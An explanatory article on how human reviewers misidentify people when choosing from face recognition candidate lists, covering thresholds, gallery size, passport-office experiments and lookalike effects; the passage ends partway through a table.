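# How people choose the wrong face from face recognition candidate lists

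## What a face search returns and what the reviewer must decide

A face recognition search compares a photograph of the person to be identified, the probe, with a database of photographs of known people, the gallery. It returns a candidate list of the gallery faces that most resemble the probe, usually with the closest first. A human reviewer then decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the probe. Reviewers often choose the wrong face, and they also choose a face when none is correct.

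The phrase "face recognition" is misleading about who makes the final decision. In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, written evidence submitted to the UK Parliament in 2021, White, Towler and colleagues pointed out that in legal and forensic work human operators make that decision when they pick from the list, and the software does not recognise anyone.

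White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) explain in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* that agencies issuing passports, visas and driving licences search applicants' photographs against existing records to catch one person applying under two names. Police forces also use these searches, typically with a still from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. UK police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national system. A trained operator looks through the results and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. Most passport applicants are honest, so a passport reviewer should usually find no match, whereas a detective hopes to find one.

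### From photograph to ranked list

The software first finds the face in the probe and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a string of numbers that describes it. Developers train these networks on very large sets of photographs labeled by identity; Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, mention one set of 4.7 million pictures of 672,000 people. The training set needs several pictures of each person, in different light and from different angles, so that the network learns to give the same face similar numbers when conditions change.

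Gallery photographs go through the same process when they enter the database. During a search, the software measures the angle or distance between the probe's template and each gallery template and converts it into a similarity score. It then returns the photographs with the highest scores in descending order, with the highest-scoring candidate at rank one.

A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, though it is easy to misread as one, and scores from different products do not share a scale. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) gave the results of several algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 produced a score of 0.41, which is a strong match because fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would score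 that high. An algorithm from 2014 produced a higher score, 0.56, but about one in 500 comparisons of different people score that high with that product, and the match failed. A low score does not prove that the photographs show different people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) warns that poor photographs of the same face can also produce low scores.

### Fixed lists and thresholds

Whoever configures the search sets the number of candidates to return and a threshold, which is the lowest similarity score a candidate may have. If the threshold is zero and the number is eight, the search always returns the eight highest-scoring faces, however low their scores, even when the gallery has no photograph of the person in the probe. NIST measures this error with the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return any candidate.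 For a list of fixed length, the rate is 100%.

Grother's conditions for a successful search include a recent leading algorithm, a photograph without serious quality problems, and a gallery that contains the person. Better algorithms cannot guarantee that the person is in the gallery.

A threshold lets the search return fewer faces, or none. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the effect on an algorithm that the Home Office had bought for police use. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

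| Threshold | Searches for people in the gallery that returned the true match at rank one | Searches for people not in the gallery that returned anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1860 | 100% | 10% |
| 2343 | 100% | 1% |
| 3052 to 3981 | 100% | 0% |
| 7727 | 95% | 0% |
| 8640 | 90% | 0% |

The true match is the gallery photograph of the person in the probe. In these tests, every true match scored at least 3981 and no wrong face scored above 3051, so any threshold between those two scores separated the true matches from the wrong faces. But the photographs were mostly of good quality and showed volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory cautions that scores vary with image quality, so users may have to adjust the threshold.

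Older software did not separate true matches from false candidates as clearly. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec product in the UK's Police National Database, the true match came first in 99.91% of searches with no threshold. A threshold of 0.9 removed every false candidate but cut the share of true matches returned at rank one to 91.9%. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had complained about a more accurate version of the national search because it produced fewer potential suspects. The forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities.

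So different users set different score thresholds. In NIST's account, an agency checking for duplicate driving licences sets a high threshold, usually gets an empty list, and asks a person to look only when a candidate scores above the threshold. For a crime-scene photograph, the threshold is zero and a person reviews every list, because a poor probe can lower the true match's score into the range of strangers' scores. Even in NIST's tests, for at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the true match first but with a score too low to distinguish it from a false match.

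The choice of setting can greatly change how many candidates the reviewer has to examine. In Grother's example, a search returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. One agency reviews all eight, while another sets a threshold of 3.0 and reviews only one.

### Five ways a review can end

Suppose a police analyst submits a still of a man stealing a bicycle, and the search returns eight custody photographs, labelled A to H in rank order.

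In one version of the story, the police have arrested the thief before, and his photograph is C, at rank three. The other seven faces are lookalikes, people who resemble the thief but are not him. (Researchers also call them foils, distractors or non-mates.) A list like this, which includes the true match, is called match-present. In the other version, the thief has no police record, so his photograph is not in the gallery. D to H each move up a place, and a new face enters at rank eight. All eight faces are then lookalikes, and the list is match-absent.

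| List | Analyst's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Match-present | C | Hit |
| Match-present | "Nobody" | Miss |
| Match-present | Any of the other seven | Misidentification |
| Match-absent | "Nobody" | Correct rejection |
| Match-absent | Any of the eight | False alarm |

The analyst cannot tell from the layout which version is the real one, because both lists have eight faces in descending order of score.

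A miss leaves the thief unidentified, while a false alarm makes a suspect of a man who had nothing to do with the bicycle. A misidentification does both, because the analyst has passed over the thief and picked a stranger.

Hits, misses and misidentifications add up to 100% of match-present lists, while false alarms and correct rejections add up to 100% of match-absent lists. A single accuracy figure for both kinds of list can make a useless reviewer look good. Someone who always answers "nobody" never finds anyone, but scores 50% on a test where half the lists are match-absent and 99% where 99 lists in 100 are. Picking at random from the nine possible answers (eight faces and "nobody") would score about 11%. When an experiment reports only overall errors, the result is hard to interpret without knowing what mix of lists the participants saw.

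### Why a list is different from a pair

A border officer who compares a passport photograph with a traveller is doing what psychologists call one-to-one matching. The officer can make only two mistakes, accepting an impostor or turning away the rightful holder. Reviewing a candidate list is a one-to-many task, which is harder to get right, partly because of simple arithmetic.

If a reviewer had a probability *p* of wrongly accepting any one lookalike and judged *n* lookalikes separately, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 34% for a list of eight lookalikes. Real values of *p* can be higher. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" ones. With *p* at 14%, the chance for eight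 lookalikes is 70%.

That illustration is a poor forecast because it treats the eight judgements as unrelated, when reviewers see the candidates together and can compare them. On a match-present list this ought to help, because candidate B may look convincing until the reviewer sees C, whose ears and jaw fit better. On a match-absent list it can mislead them. A reviewer can easily shift from asking "is this him?" to asking "which of these is most like him?", and one of the eight will always look most like the probe, even when the man is missing from the list.

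### The 1999 baseline

Psychologists had measured performance on this kind of task well before many reviewers worked from computer-generated lists. The standard reference is *Verification of face identities from images captured on video* (Bruce, Henderson and colleagues, 1999). Participants saw a face from high-quality video above an array of ten photographs. They had to say whether the person was in the array and, if so, which photograph showed him. In the first experiment, he appeared in half of the arrays.

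The researchers built the arrays from photographs of young men of similar general appearance, without using software to pick the faces. Conditions were about as favorable as such a test allows, with good lighting, matching full-face views, and both pictures taken on the same day, only minutes apart according to White and colleagues. The main difference was the camera, since one picture came from videotape and the other was a still photograph. Participants had nothing to remember and no deadline.

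McNeill, Suchomska and Strathie (2015) report in *Expert facial comparison evidence* that people picked the right man from about 70% of the arrays of faces that included him, and picked somebody from roughly 30% of the arrays that did not. People did worse when the two pictures being compared differed in viewpoint or expression.

Matching photographs of strangers is hard, even with both pictures in view and no time limit. People do far better with faces they know, even in very poor video.

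In a second experiment, the right man was in every array, and participants knew it, so they had only to choose the best of ten. They still chose wrongly about 20% of the time on average, and far more often for some faces, according to *Recognition of unfamiliar faces*, a review by three of the original researchers, Hancock, Bruce and Burton. These errors were all confusions between one face and another, since participants could not wrongly decide that the man was missing or be misled by an array without him. Short video clips helped only slightly, even though participants could replay them as often as they wanted, and colour made little difference.

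People in these tests chose somebody from about 30% of match-absent arrays of ten, far less often than errors on single pairs of photographs might suggest. McNeill and colleagues put the error rate in pair tests at around 20%. If people wrongly accepted a fifth of lookalikes and judged each one separately, they would choose somebody from almost 90% of these arrays. Perhaps seeing ten faces together makes people stricter about each one. But the pair tests used different photographs, and their 20% includes failures to match two pictures of the same person, so the lookalikes in the arrays may just have been easier to reject.

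## Experiments with a working passport search system

Bruce and colleagues picked the faces in their 1999 arrays without software. In 2015 White and colleagues published the first test of how well people review lists from a search system in operational use. The Australian Passport Office used the system to screen new applications for fraud. Passport staff who reviewed such lists every day gave the wrong answer on about half of them, and so did people with no training.

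### How the researchers built the lists

All the photographs came from real passport applications by Australians who had agreed to let researchers use them. White and colleagues started with 20,000 people who had applied at least twice. They dropped 5,810 who were wearing glasses or had their mouths open, then sampled children, adolescents and adults from the rest.

The probe for each list was one person's application photograph. Cognitec's DBScan, a commercial algorithm that the passport office used for its own checks, searched a gallery of more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces with the highest similarity scores. In half the lists, the match-present ones, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked lookalike with a photograph from an earlier application by the same person. They randomly chose which applicants got match-present and match-absent lists, separately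 for each participant, so that neither kind of list had easier faces.

The researchers also shuffled the eight positions, so a face's place on the screen did not indicate its rank. The study therefore cannot show whether reviewers favour the top-ranked candidate.

The researchers put the true match in the list whether or not the search would have found it, so the scores measure only the reviewer's accuracy. In a NIST benchmark, the same algorithm placed the true match among its top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million police photographs. White and colleagues compared that figure with their own results to argue that human error halves the accuracy of the whole system.

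The study used DBScan 4.1, which is now old. A newer algorithm would miss fewer true matches and, with a well-chosen threshold, spare reviewers many match-absent lists. But the lookalikes it returned could be harder to reject, so it's unclear whether reviewers would score better or worse today.

### Children, adolescents and adults

In the first experiment, 36 students each reviewed 300 lists. For each list, they had to say whether the applicant was in it and, if so, pick the right photograph. The researchers didn't tell them that the applicant appeared in half the lists, or whether their answers were right. The students could look at each list for as long as they liked, but on average they finished in 50 minutes, or about ten seconds a list. The researchers left another six students out of the analysis because they ran out of time in the one-hour session.

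| Applicants | Average age in the probe | Average years since the earlier photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 10.0 | 6.2 | 39.0% |
| Adolescents | 18.2 | 6.3 | 41.1% |
| Adults | 43.4 | 9.7 | 45.1% |

The adults' photographs were the easiest to match, even though they were the furthest apart in time. The gap was longer for adults because an Australian adult's passport lasts ten years and a child's lasts five. But a typical child in the experiment was ten in the probe and not quite four in the earlier photograph, and a face changes far more between those ages than between 34 and 43.

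Students found the true match most often for adults, less often for adolescents, and least often for children. They made more misses and more misidentifications with children than with adults, but only more misidentifications with adolescents.

Age mattered much less on match-absent lists. The students rejected lookalikes of children about as well as lookalikes of adults, and did slightly worse with adolescents. Growth therefore seems to cause errors mainly by making the true match look unlike the probe. There is then a good chance that one of the seven lookalikes on the list resembles the child's new photograph more closely than the child's old one does.

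Even the adult score was well below the 1999 score, when the two pictures of each man were taken only minutes apart. Passport photographs have to meet strict quality rules, and police reviewers rarely have pictures this good.

### Passport staff against untrained people

The students' inexperience could have explained their errors, so for the second experiment White and colleagues tested two groups of staff at the passport office during their normal working day.

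The first group was 24 review staff. They had a little training and checked candidate lists as one step in deciding whether an applicant was eligible for a passport. Passport officers using the software averaged about 60 lists a day, or well over 10,000 a year. The second group was seven facial examiners, who handled the suspected frauds that review staff had flagged. They spent much of their time comparing faces in detail, and some of them gave forensic evidence in court. The researchers compared both groups with 48 untrained students and members of the public.

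Each participant reviewed 180 lists with the same mix of ages as before. Half of the lists contained a true match. This time the faces stayed on screen for at most 18 seconds, and then the participant had to answer.

| Group | People | Correct answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% | 12.8 points |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% | 15.9 points |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | 16.9 points |

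The half-point difference between the review staff and the untrained people is far too small to mean anything. In 2014, White and colleagues had also found that passport officers matched faces no better than students did on simpler tasks. White concluded that "mere practice does not improve this" in a 2015 University of New South Wales press release, *Expert passport officers better at detecting fraud using face recognition technology*.

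One likely reason is that reviewers get little feedback. A reviewer who clears a fraudulent applicant will probably never hear about it. White and colleagues cite other experiments in which people got better at matching faces once someone told them which answers were right.

The examiners' lead of about 21 percentage points is large, since it means they gave over 40% more correct answers than the review staff. But there were only seven examiners and their scores varied a lot, so a standard 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 53% to 85%. The data are good evidence that examiners do better than review staff, but they don't show precisely how much better. The examiners still made errors in 31% of their decisions. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020) describes this as one error in every four decisions, but it is nearer to one in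 three.

The time limit may have made the gap between examiners and untrained people look smaller than it is. It probably affected the untrained people little, since the students in the first experiment took only about ten seconds per list even though they were free to take longer. For examiners, having 18 seconds to compare a probe with eight small photographs differs greatly from normal casework. White and colleagues cite earlier research in which examiners' advantage over other people was clearest when they had longer to look.

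The researchers could not tell why the examiners did better, because they had no record of how well the examiners matched faces before starting the job. The examiners may have had a natural talent for faces. The passport office had no formal selection process at the time, but people who believed they were good at the work may have been more likely to stay. Examiners also worked alongside other specialists, discussed cases with them and got feedback, which may have improved their skill.

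All the staff also knew they were taking a test, as White and colleagues noted in 2020. People may concentrate harder in a test than on the fiftieth list of an ordinary day, or they may concentrate less because a wrong answer has no consequences for an applicant.

### What a score of 48% hides

On average, the review staff scored below the 50% they would have got by answering "nobody" to every list. The students in the first experiment scored clearly below 50% even on adult faces.

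Looking at the faces did help the participants, who scored far above the 11% that random picking would give. Separating the outcomes shows that they found many of the true matches, but in doing so also chose many strangers.

White and colleagues compared the examiners with the other two groups on each outcome:

- On match-absent lists, examiners made about 25 points fewer false alarms.
- On match-present lists, they made about 18 points more hits and about 20 points fewer misidentifications.
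- Their rate of misses was not significantly different.

Surprisingly, the examiners wrongly answered "nobody" about as often as everyone else. They did better because, when they chose a face, it was much more likely to be the right one. White and colleagues suggest that examiners' expertise may lie in detecting differences between faces. With only seven examiners, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest difference in how often the groups wrongly answered "nobody".

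The three groups did not differ significantly in how readily they chose a face, so the examiners' results were not simply due to a greater reluctance to choose. The researchers measured this with a response bias score called the criterion, which is separate from how good people are at the task. Zero means no leaning either way, and a negative score means a leaning towards choosing. The averages were −0.09 for untrained people, −0.03 for review staff and 0.06 for examiners.

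These scores also make it possible to estimate the actual rates. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false alarm rate, then with half the lists match-present:

overall accuracy = ½ × (*H* + 1 − *F*)

criterion = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes zero. Each group's accuracy and criterion are known, which leaves two equations and two unknowns.

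| Group | Estimated hits | Estimated false alarms | Estimated correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 51% | 56% | 44% |
| Passport review staff | 49% | 53% | 47% |
| Facial examiners | 67% | 29% | 71% |

These figures are approximate because an average of individual criterion scores does not convert exactly into average rates. They match the reported gaps between the groups to within about two points.

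On these estimates, the review staff chose the right person from about half of the lists that included the applicant. They chose a stranger slightly more often than that, from just over half of the lists that did not include the applicant. Even the examiners chose a stranger from more than a quarter of those lists.

Errors on match-present lists were either misses (answering "nobody" when the applicant was there) or misidentifications (choosing the wrong face). In UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), White wrote that the average person in the 2015 study chose the wrong person 40% of the time. If he meant 40% of all lists, untrained people made each type of error on roughly a quarter of match-present lists. If he meant 40% of match-present lists only, misidentifications were much more common than misses. On either reading, at least three-quarters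 of all the errors that untrained people made came from choosing the wrong face.

The even split between match-present and match-absent lists is the least realistic part of the design. White and colleagues chose it because they had little time with the staff and needed enough lists of each kind to measure performance on both. They cite a report that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, a reviewer checking 60 lists a day would see a true match about once every seven working days, even if the search always returned the match when there was one.

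People who rarely see a target tend to overlook it when it appears. White and colleagues cite an experiment on checking photo identity cards in which people detected fewer impostors when impostors were rare. They suspect that reviewers at work may therefore do substantially worse than their participants did. This seems likely for misses, but reviewers who rarely expect a match may also choose fewer strangers, which would make the false alarm rate in a real passport office lower than the estimates above.

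### Differences between individual reviewers

The group averages conceal a very wide spread. Among the passport staff, White and colleagues found individual scores from 20% to 85%.

The person who scored 20% could have been right on at most 40% of match-absent lists, even if they found none of the true matches, so they must have picked a stranger from at least 60% of them. Somebody who scored 85% must have been right on at least 70% of match-present lists and at least 70% of match-absent ones. An applicant's chance of a correct decision depended heavily on who reviewed the list.

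Experience did not explain the differences in accuracy. The review staff had worked for the passport office for between two months and 26 years, with an average of just over eight years. The rank correlation between their length of employment and their accuracy was −0.25, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and zero would mean no relationship. Longer-serving staff therefore tended to be slightly less accurate, but with 24 people the correlation was not significant. For the seven examiners it was exactly zero. A sample this small cannot rule out a slight benefit from experience, though it makes a large one unlikely.

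Some of the spread could have been luck or a bad day, so researchers have to test the same people twice to find out how stable these differences are. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, did this with 114 students and a modified version of the passport task, which used the same algorithm but showed only four candidates for each applicant. The students first compared each candidate with the probe separately and rated how sure they were on a five-point scale. They then looked at all four together and could change their ratings. A week later they did the task again with different faces.

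The rank correlation between performance in the two sessions was 0.60. People who did well in the first week mostly did well in the second, but there were plenty of exceptions. Other measures were weaker predictors of performance on the candidate lists in the second week. The Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which people decide whether pairs of photographs taken on the same day show the same person, had a correlation of 0.46 with that performance. A test of memory for faces and a questionnaire about how good people thought they were at recognising faces each had a correlation of 0.41.

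The students in this study were right about 70% of the time, far more often than the untrained people tested in 2015. The lists were shorter, the students compared the faces one at a time, the photographs were larger, and there was no 18-second limit, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

A specialist job title does not guarantee a high score either. White and colleagues concluded in 2020 that accuracy varies widely within every group researchers have tested, including professional examiners, and that the scores of professionals and untrained people often overlap considerably. They recommended testing each person instead of relying on their role. In the 2015 figures, the examiners' standard deviation was 17 points, so an examiner one standard deviation below the group's average would have scored about 52%, hardly better than a typical member of the review staff.

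### Faces of different ethnicities

People usually find it harder to match faces from an ethnic group other than their own. White and colleagues had not designed their second experiment to study this effect, but the applicants were as diverse as Australian passport holders, so they checked the data for it afterwards. Three judges classified 587 of the 720 applicants as Caucasian and 133 as non-Caucasian.

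Participants were right on 52.3% of the lists for non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% of those for Caucasian applicants. Earlier studies would suggest the opposite. The difference came from participants choosing fewer wrong faces when the applicant was not Caucasian. They made clearly fewer misidentifications and also fewer false alarms, though the difference in false alarms was of borderline significance. The pattern was similar for untrained people, review staff and examiners.

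The most likely explanation is the make-up of the gallery. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so a search for a Caucasian applicant can draw on many more similar faces and return closer lookalikes. White and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. They thought of the comparison after collecting the data, and "non-Caucasian" combines groups that may have little in common. The result could easily be reversed in a country with a different population, or in a police gallery with a different make-up.

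The errors on match-absent lists are further reason to think the lookalikes made the task harder. In 1999, people chose a face from about 30% of match-absent arrays of ten. By the estimates above, untrained people in 2015 did so from more than half of their match-absent lists, which had only eight faces. The long gap between passport photographs can explain why people missed the true match, but not why they chose someone from a list without one. White and colleagues attributed the extra false alarms to the software, which had picked its lookalikes from a far larger collection of faces than the researchers had in 1999.

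## Why the candidates look so alike

Two strangers picked at random seldom look much alike, but the strangers on a candidate list are the closest lookalikes out of thousands or millions of people. Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes, and a better algorithm may also be better at finding them.

### How gallery size works

Suppose an agency sets its threshold so that only one comparison in a million between different people scores high enough to pass. That proportion is the false match rate. Multiplying it by the number of other people in the gallery gives the expected number of lookalikes above the threshold:

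expected lookalikes = gallery size × false match rate

| Gallery size | False match rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 24,000 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 19 million | 19,000 | 190 | 19 |
| 49 million | 49,000 | 490 | 49 |

One million is roughly the size of the Australian passport gallery in the 2015 experiments, and 19 million is the number of UK custody photographs. The largest figure comes from a Michigan search of about 49 million photographs, mentioned in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). These calculations treat every photograph as a different person, so their results are somewhat too high for police galleries, where many people appear more than once.

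A search that always returns eight faces has no similarity threshold, so the larger the gallery, the more closely the eighth face will generally resemble the probe. In a gallery of 500, about one stranger in 60 resembles the probe at least as closely as the eighth lookalike does. In a gallery of a million it is one in 125,000, and in a gallery of 19 million it is one in 2.4 million. The reviewer sees eight faces in each case, and the layout doesn't show how many people were searched.

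The true match's score depends on two photographs, the probe and the earlier picture of the same person, so it stays the same if the agency adds another million strangers to the gallery. The highest score among the strangers can only rise or stay the same. As the gallery grows, the gap between the two scores narrows, and eventually a stranger may score higher than the true match.

Two studies cited by Argueta and colleagues support this. In a 2024 study by Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, strangers' scores rose with the number of people in the gallery, while true-match scores hardly changed. In *Face identification in large galleries* (2016), Vareto, Costa and Schwartz tested galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. The share of searches that ranked the true match first fell roughly in line with the logarithm of gallery size, so each doubling of the gallery reduced that share by about the same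 amount.

A larger gallery can help the true match in one way, by holding more photographs of the same person. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that the top-ranked strangers in a search scored higher than ordinary pairs of strangers, as expected, but that true matches from a search also scored higher than ordinary pairs of the same person. This is probably because a search ranks a person by whichever of their gallery photographs best fits the probe.

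### Why software copes better than people

Good algorithms can search very large galleries of clear photographs with little loss of accuracy. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, reported that a Microsoft algorithm left the true match out of its top 50 in 0.04% of searches of a gallery of 640,000 people. With 12 million people in the gallery, the figure was 0.06%, or two more misses in every 10,000 searches.

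Those searches are harder for the reviewer. The true match still comes back, but the other faces on the list now come from a pool almost twenty times as large.

Gallery size affects the software's results too when the probe is poor. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) ran searches with ten separately trained copies of the AdaFace algorithm and counted how often all ten ranked the same person first. They used police photographs of Black men and searched for people who were in the gallery. With clear probes, the ten copies agreed in nearly every search, whether the gallery held 2,500 people or 12,500.

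The researchers then shrank the probes to 14 by 14 pixels, leaving about five pixels between the eyes. All ten copies agreed in 46% of searches of the smaller gallery and 33% of searches of the larger one. When they agreed, they had nearly always found the right person. In the other searches, at least one copy ranked someone else first, and the larger gallery contained more people who could take that place.

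### Which people in the gallery count

Argueta and colleagues point out in a footnote that the number of close lookalikes depends on how many people in the gallery are from the same demographic group as the person in the probe. If a gallery doubles in size but all the new photographs are of women, a search for a man will return much the same list as before.

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, measured the effect with 333 volunteers and five commercial algorithms. For each volunteer, they found the score that only 1% of comparisons with other people exceeded. For all five algorithms, this score was higher when the comparisons were between people of the same sex and race. A commercial iris recognition algorithm, run as a control, showed no such effect.

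Sex and race explained only about 10% of the variation in face scores on average, but a candidate list contains only the highest scores, where a small shift can greatly change who appears. A hypothetical gallery contains 500,000 men and 500,000 women. If the probe shows a man who isn't in the gallery, and one man in 100,000 and one woman in 10 million would score above the threshold, the search should return five men on average and one woman in every 20 searches. Adding another 500,000 men would roughly double the number of lookalikes, while adding 500,000 women would barely change it.

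Howard and colleagues point out that when Black men are the largest group in a police gallery, a search for a Black man who is not in it will tend to produce a higher-scoring stranger at rank one than a search for a white woman who is not in it. The same reasoning fits the 2015 passport results, in which participants chose fewer wrong faces for applicants from outside the Caucasian majority.

The software uses sex and race because they help to distinguish people. When Howard and colleagues removed the score patterns linked to sex and race, strangers who shared both were scored as less similar to each other, but the separation between the scores for true matches and those for strangers also shrank.

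### An experiment with three gallery sizes

The arithmetic shows that larger galleries contain closer lookalikes by the software's measure. Argueta and colleagues examined whether people are more likely to mistake these lookalikes for the right person. Their experiment tested the memory of eyewitnesses, who see a photo lineup after the police have found a suspect. No participant reviewed a candidate list with the probe in view.

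The participants were 104 people recruited at the University of Notre Dame. For each lineup, they studied a photograph of a man and then sorted eight more photographs into pictures of him and pictures of other men. They could not go on until they had sorted them all correctly, which usually took between one and five minutes. After a break of about a minute, they saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man they remembered.

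Five of the six photographs in each lineup were fillers, pictures of other men who moderately resembled the target. In some lineups, the sixth photograph showed the target himself. In the rest, it showed the top-ranked lookalike from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs, all of Black men.

| Gallery searched | Average similarity of the lookalike to the man | Chose the lookalike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody (correct) |
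|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.181 | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% |
| 5,000 | 0.249 | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% |
| 24,000 | 0.406 | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% |

Participants chose the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as lookalikes from the smaller galleries. When that lookalike was in the lineup, they chose someone nearly as often as when the right man was in it (62.5% compared with 69.6%).

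Errors rose with the number of photographs, but unevenly. Going from 500 to 5,000 photographs barely changed the number of errors, while going from 5,000 to 24,000 more than doubled it. If each doubling had roughly the same effect, the first step would have raised errors more, because it was a tenfold increase and the second was less than fivefold.

The galleries differed in more than size. The researchers drew the two smaller galleries from one release of the photograph collection and the largest from a later release, because the first did not have enough suitable pictures. They also tested the largest gallery only in a second phase, after replacing two of the six men whom participants had to remember. The results for the smaller galleries combine both phases, so some of them come from different men and different participants than the results for the largest gallery.

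Fillers came from the same part of the ranking in every lineup, but participants chose them about eight to ten percentage points more often in the lineups for the largest gallery. The difference was not statistically significant, but it accounts for nearly half of the overall rise in wrong choices. A closer lookalike doesn't obviously explain why people would pick the other five men more often, especially when they judged the photographs one at a time. Perhaps the replacement men were harder to remember.

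People in the second phase may have been readier to choose somebody, but comparing the lookalike with the fillers in the same lineup partly controls for this. In the lineups for the two smaller galleries, participants chose the lookalike about 1.3 times as often as the average filler. For the largest gallery, they chose it about 2.4 times as often.

The biggest weakness is the small number of faces. Only eight men served as the person to remember, and only six of them had a lookalike from the largest gallery. The 20.19% comes from 21 choices in 104 lineups, which all drew on the same six lookalikes. One or two unusually good lookalikes could have produced much of the increase. The significance tests don't account for this reuse of faces, because they treat each lineup as a separate observation.

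Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is thinner. Participants who chose somebody rated their confidence at 6.18 out of 10 for the largest gallery, 5.44 for the middle one and 5.80 for the smallest. The rating for the largest gallery differs significantly from the rating for the middle one but not from that for the smallest, and the ratings cover choices of fillers as well as lookalikes.

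The experiment supports the idea that people find closer algorithmic lookalikes more convincing, but it doesn't show how fast errors grow with gallery size. The researchers expect the same mechanism to affect someone choosing from a candidate list, because every candidate near the top will resemble the probe more closely. This is reasonable, though a reviewer can look back and forth between two photographs, while a witness has to rely on memory.

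### Old and new algorithms from the same company

Some people in a gallery really do look like the person in the probe photo, but whether the reviewer sees them depends on the algorithm. A crude algorithm may fill half the list with people whose photos share little more than a hairline and a camera angle with the probe, and rank the closest lookalike 400th. A better algorithm should move that lookalike to the top.

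In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* (*Forensic Science International*, 2024), Clothier, Michalski and colleagues tested whether this makes the reviewer's job harder. They gave 40 novices 120 candidate lists of eight faces each, some from an older algorithm and some from a newer one by the same company. With the newer algorithm's lists, the novices made more misidentifications, felt less confident and took longer to answer.

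Argueta and colleagues report that reviewers found the true match less often when it was on the list and correctly answered "nobody" less often when it was not. If reviewers had only become more or less cautious, they would normally have done better on one kind of list and worse on the other. Doing worse on both means that the faces had become harder to tell apart.

The slower answers and lower confidence support the same conclusion and suggest that the novices noticed the difficulty. This is mildly reassuring, because a reviewer who feels unsure can ask someone else.

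Comparing two generations of one company's software was sensible, but other companies' algorithms may not have changed in the same way. The participants were also novices. The passport examiners in the 2015 study did much better than untrained people with lists from an old algorithm, but with lists from a new one, their accuracy might fall by more or less than the novices' did.

The candidates may look alike partly because good algorithms now rate similarity much as people who are good at matching faces do. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder, which found that algorithms' judgments are closest to those of the people who score highest on face-recognition tests. If a strong algorithm and a strong reviewer find the same faces similar, they will often make the same false matches,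 whereas older algorithms made mistakes that a person could spot at a glance.

The overlap between the faces that software and people find hard to distinguish is far from complete. Argueta and colleagues noticed that their participants relied heavily on hairstyle, and sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a man because he had cut off his braids. Developers train face recognition software to match faces despite such changes. Two men with the same bone structure but different hair could therefore get a high similarity score and still be easy for a person to tell apart, even if hair is a poor reason for doing so.

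### The mistakes that people catch

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem more directly in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. Using four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy, they collected pairs of different people whom algorithms would wrongly accept as the same person. They then asked 801 volunteers without training in face comparison to judge the pairs.

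The pairs came from good, passport-style photographs of 2,087 people. The gallery is small, but comparing everyone in it with everyone else gives about 2.2 million pairs. For each algorithm, the researchers sorted the high-scoring pairs of strangers into three bands by the false match rate at which the algorithm would accept them. They removed twins and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

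A pair in the least strict band would pass a threshold set for a false match rate of one in 1,000 but fail at one in 10,000. A pair in the strictest band would pass at one in 100,000 but fail at one in a million. Each volunteer judged nine such pairs from a single algorithm, mixed in random order with three pairs that did show the same person. The volunteers had no time limit, and the researchers told them nothing about the algorithm or its scores.

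Overall, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of the strangers in the least strict band as the same person and 21% in the strictest. The researchers published the results for each algorithm as signal detection scores, from which the approximate acceptance rates follow:

| False match rates covered by the band | Algorithm A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
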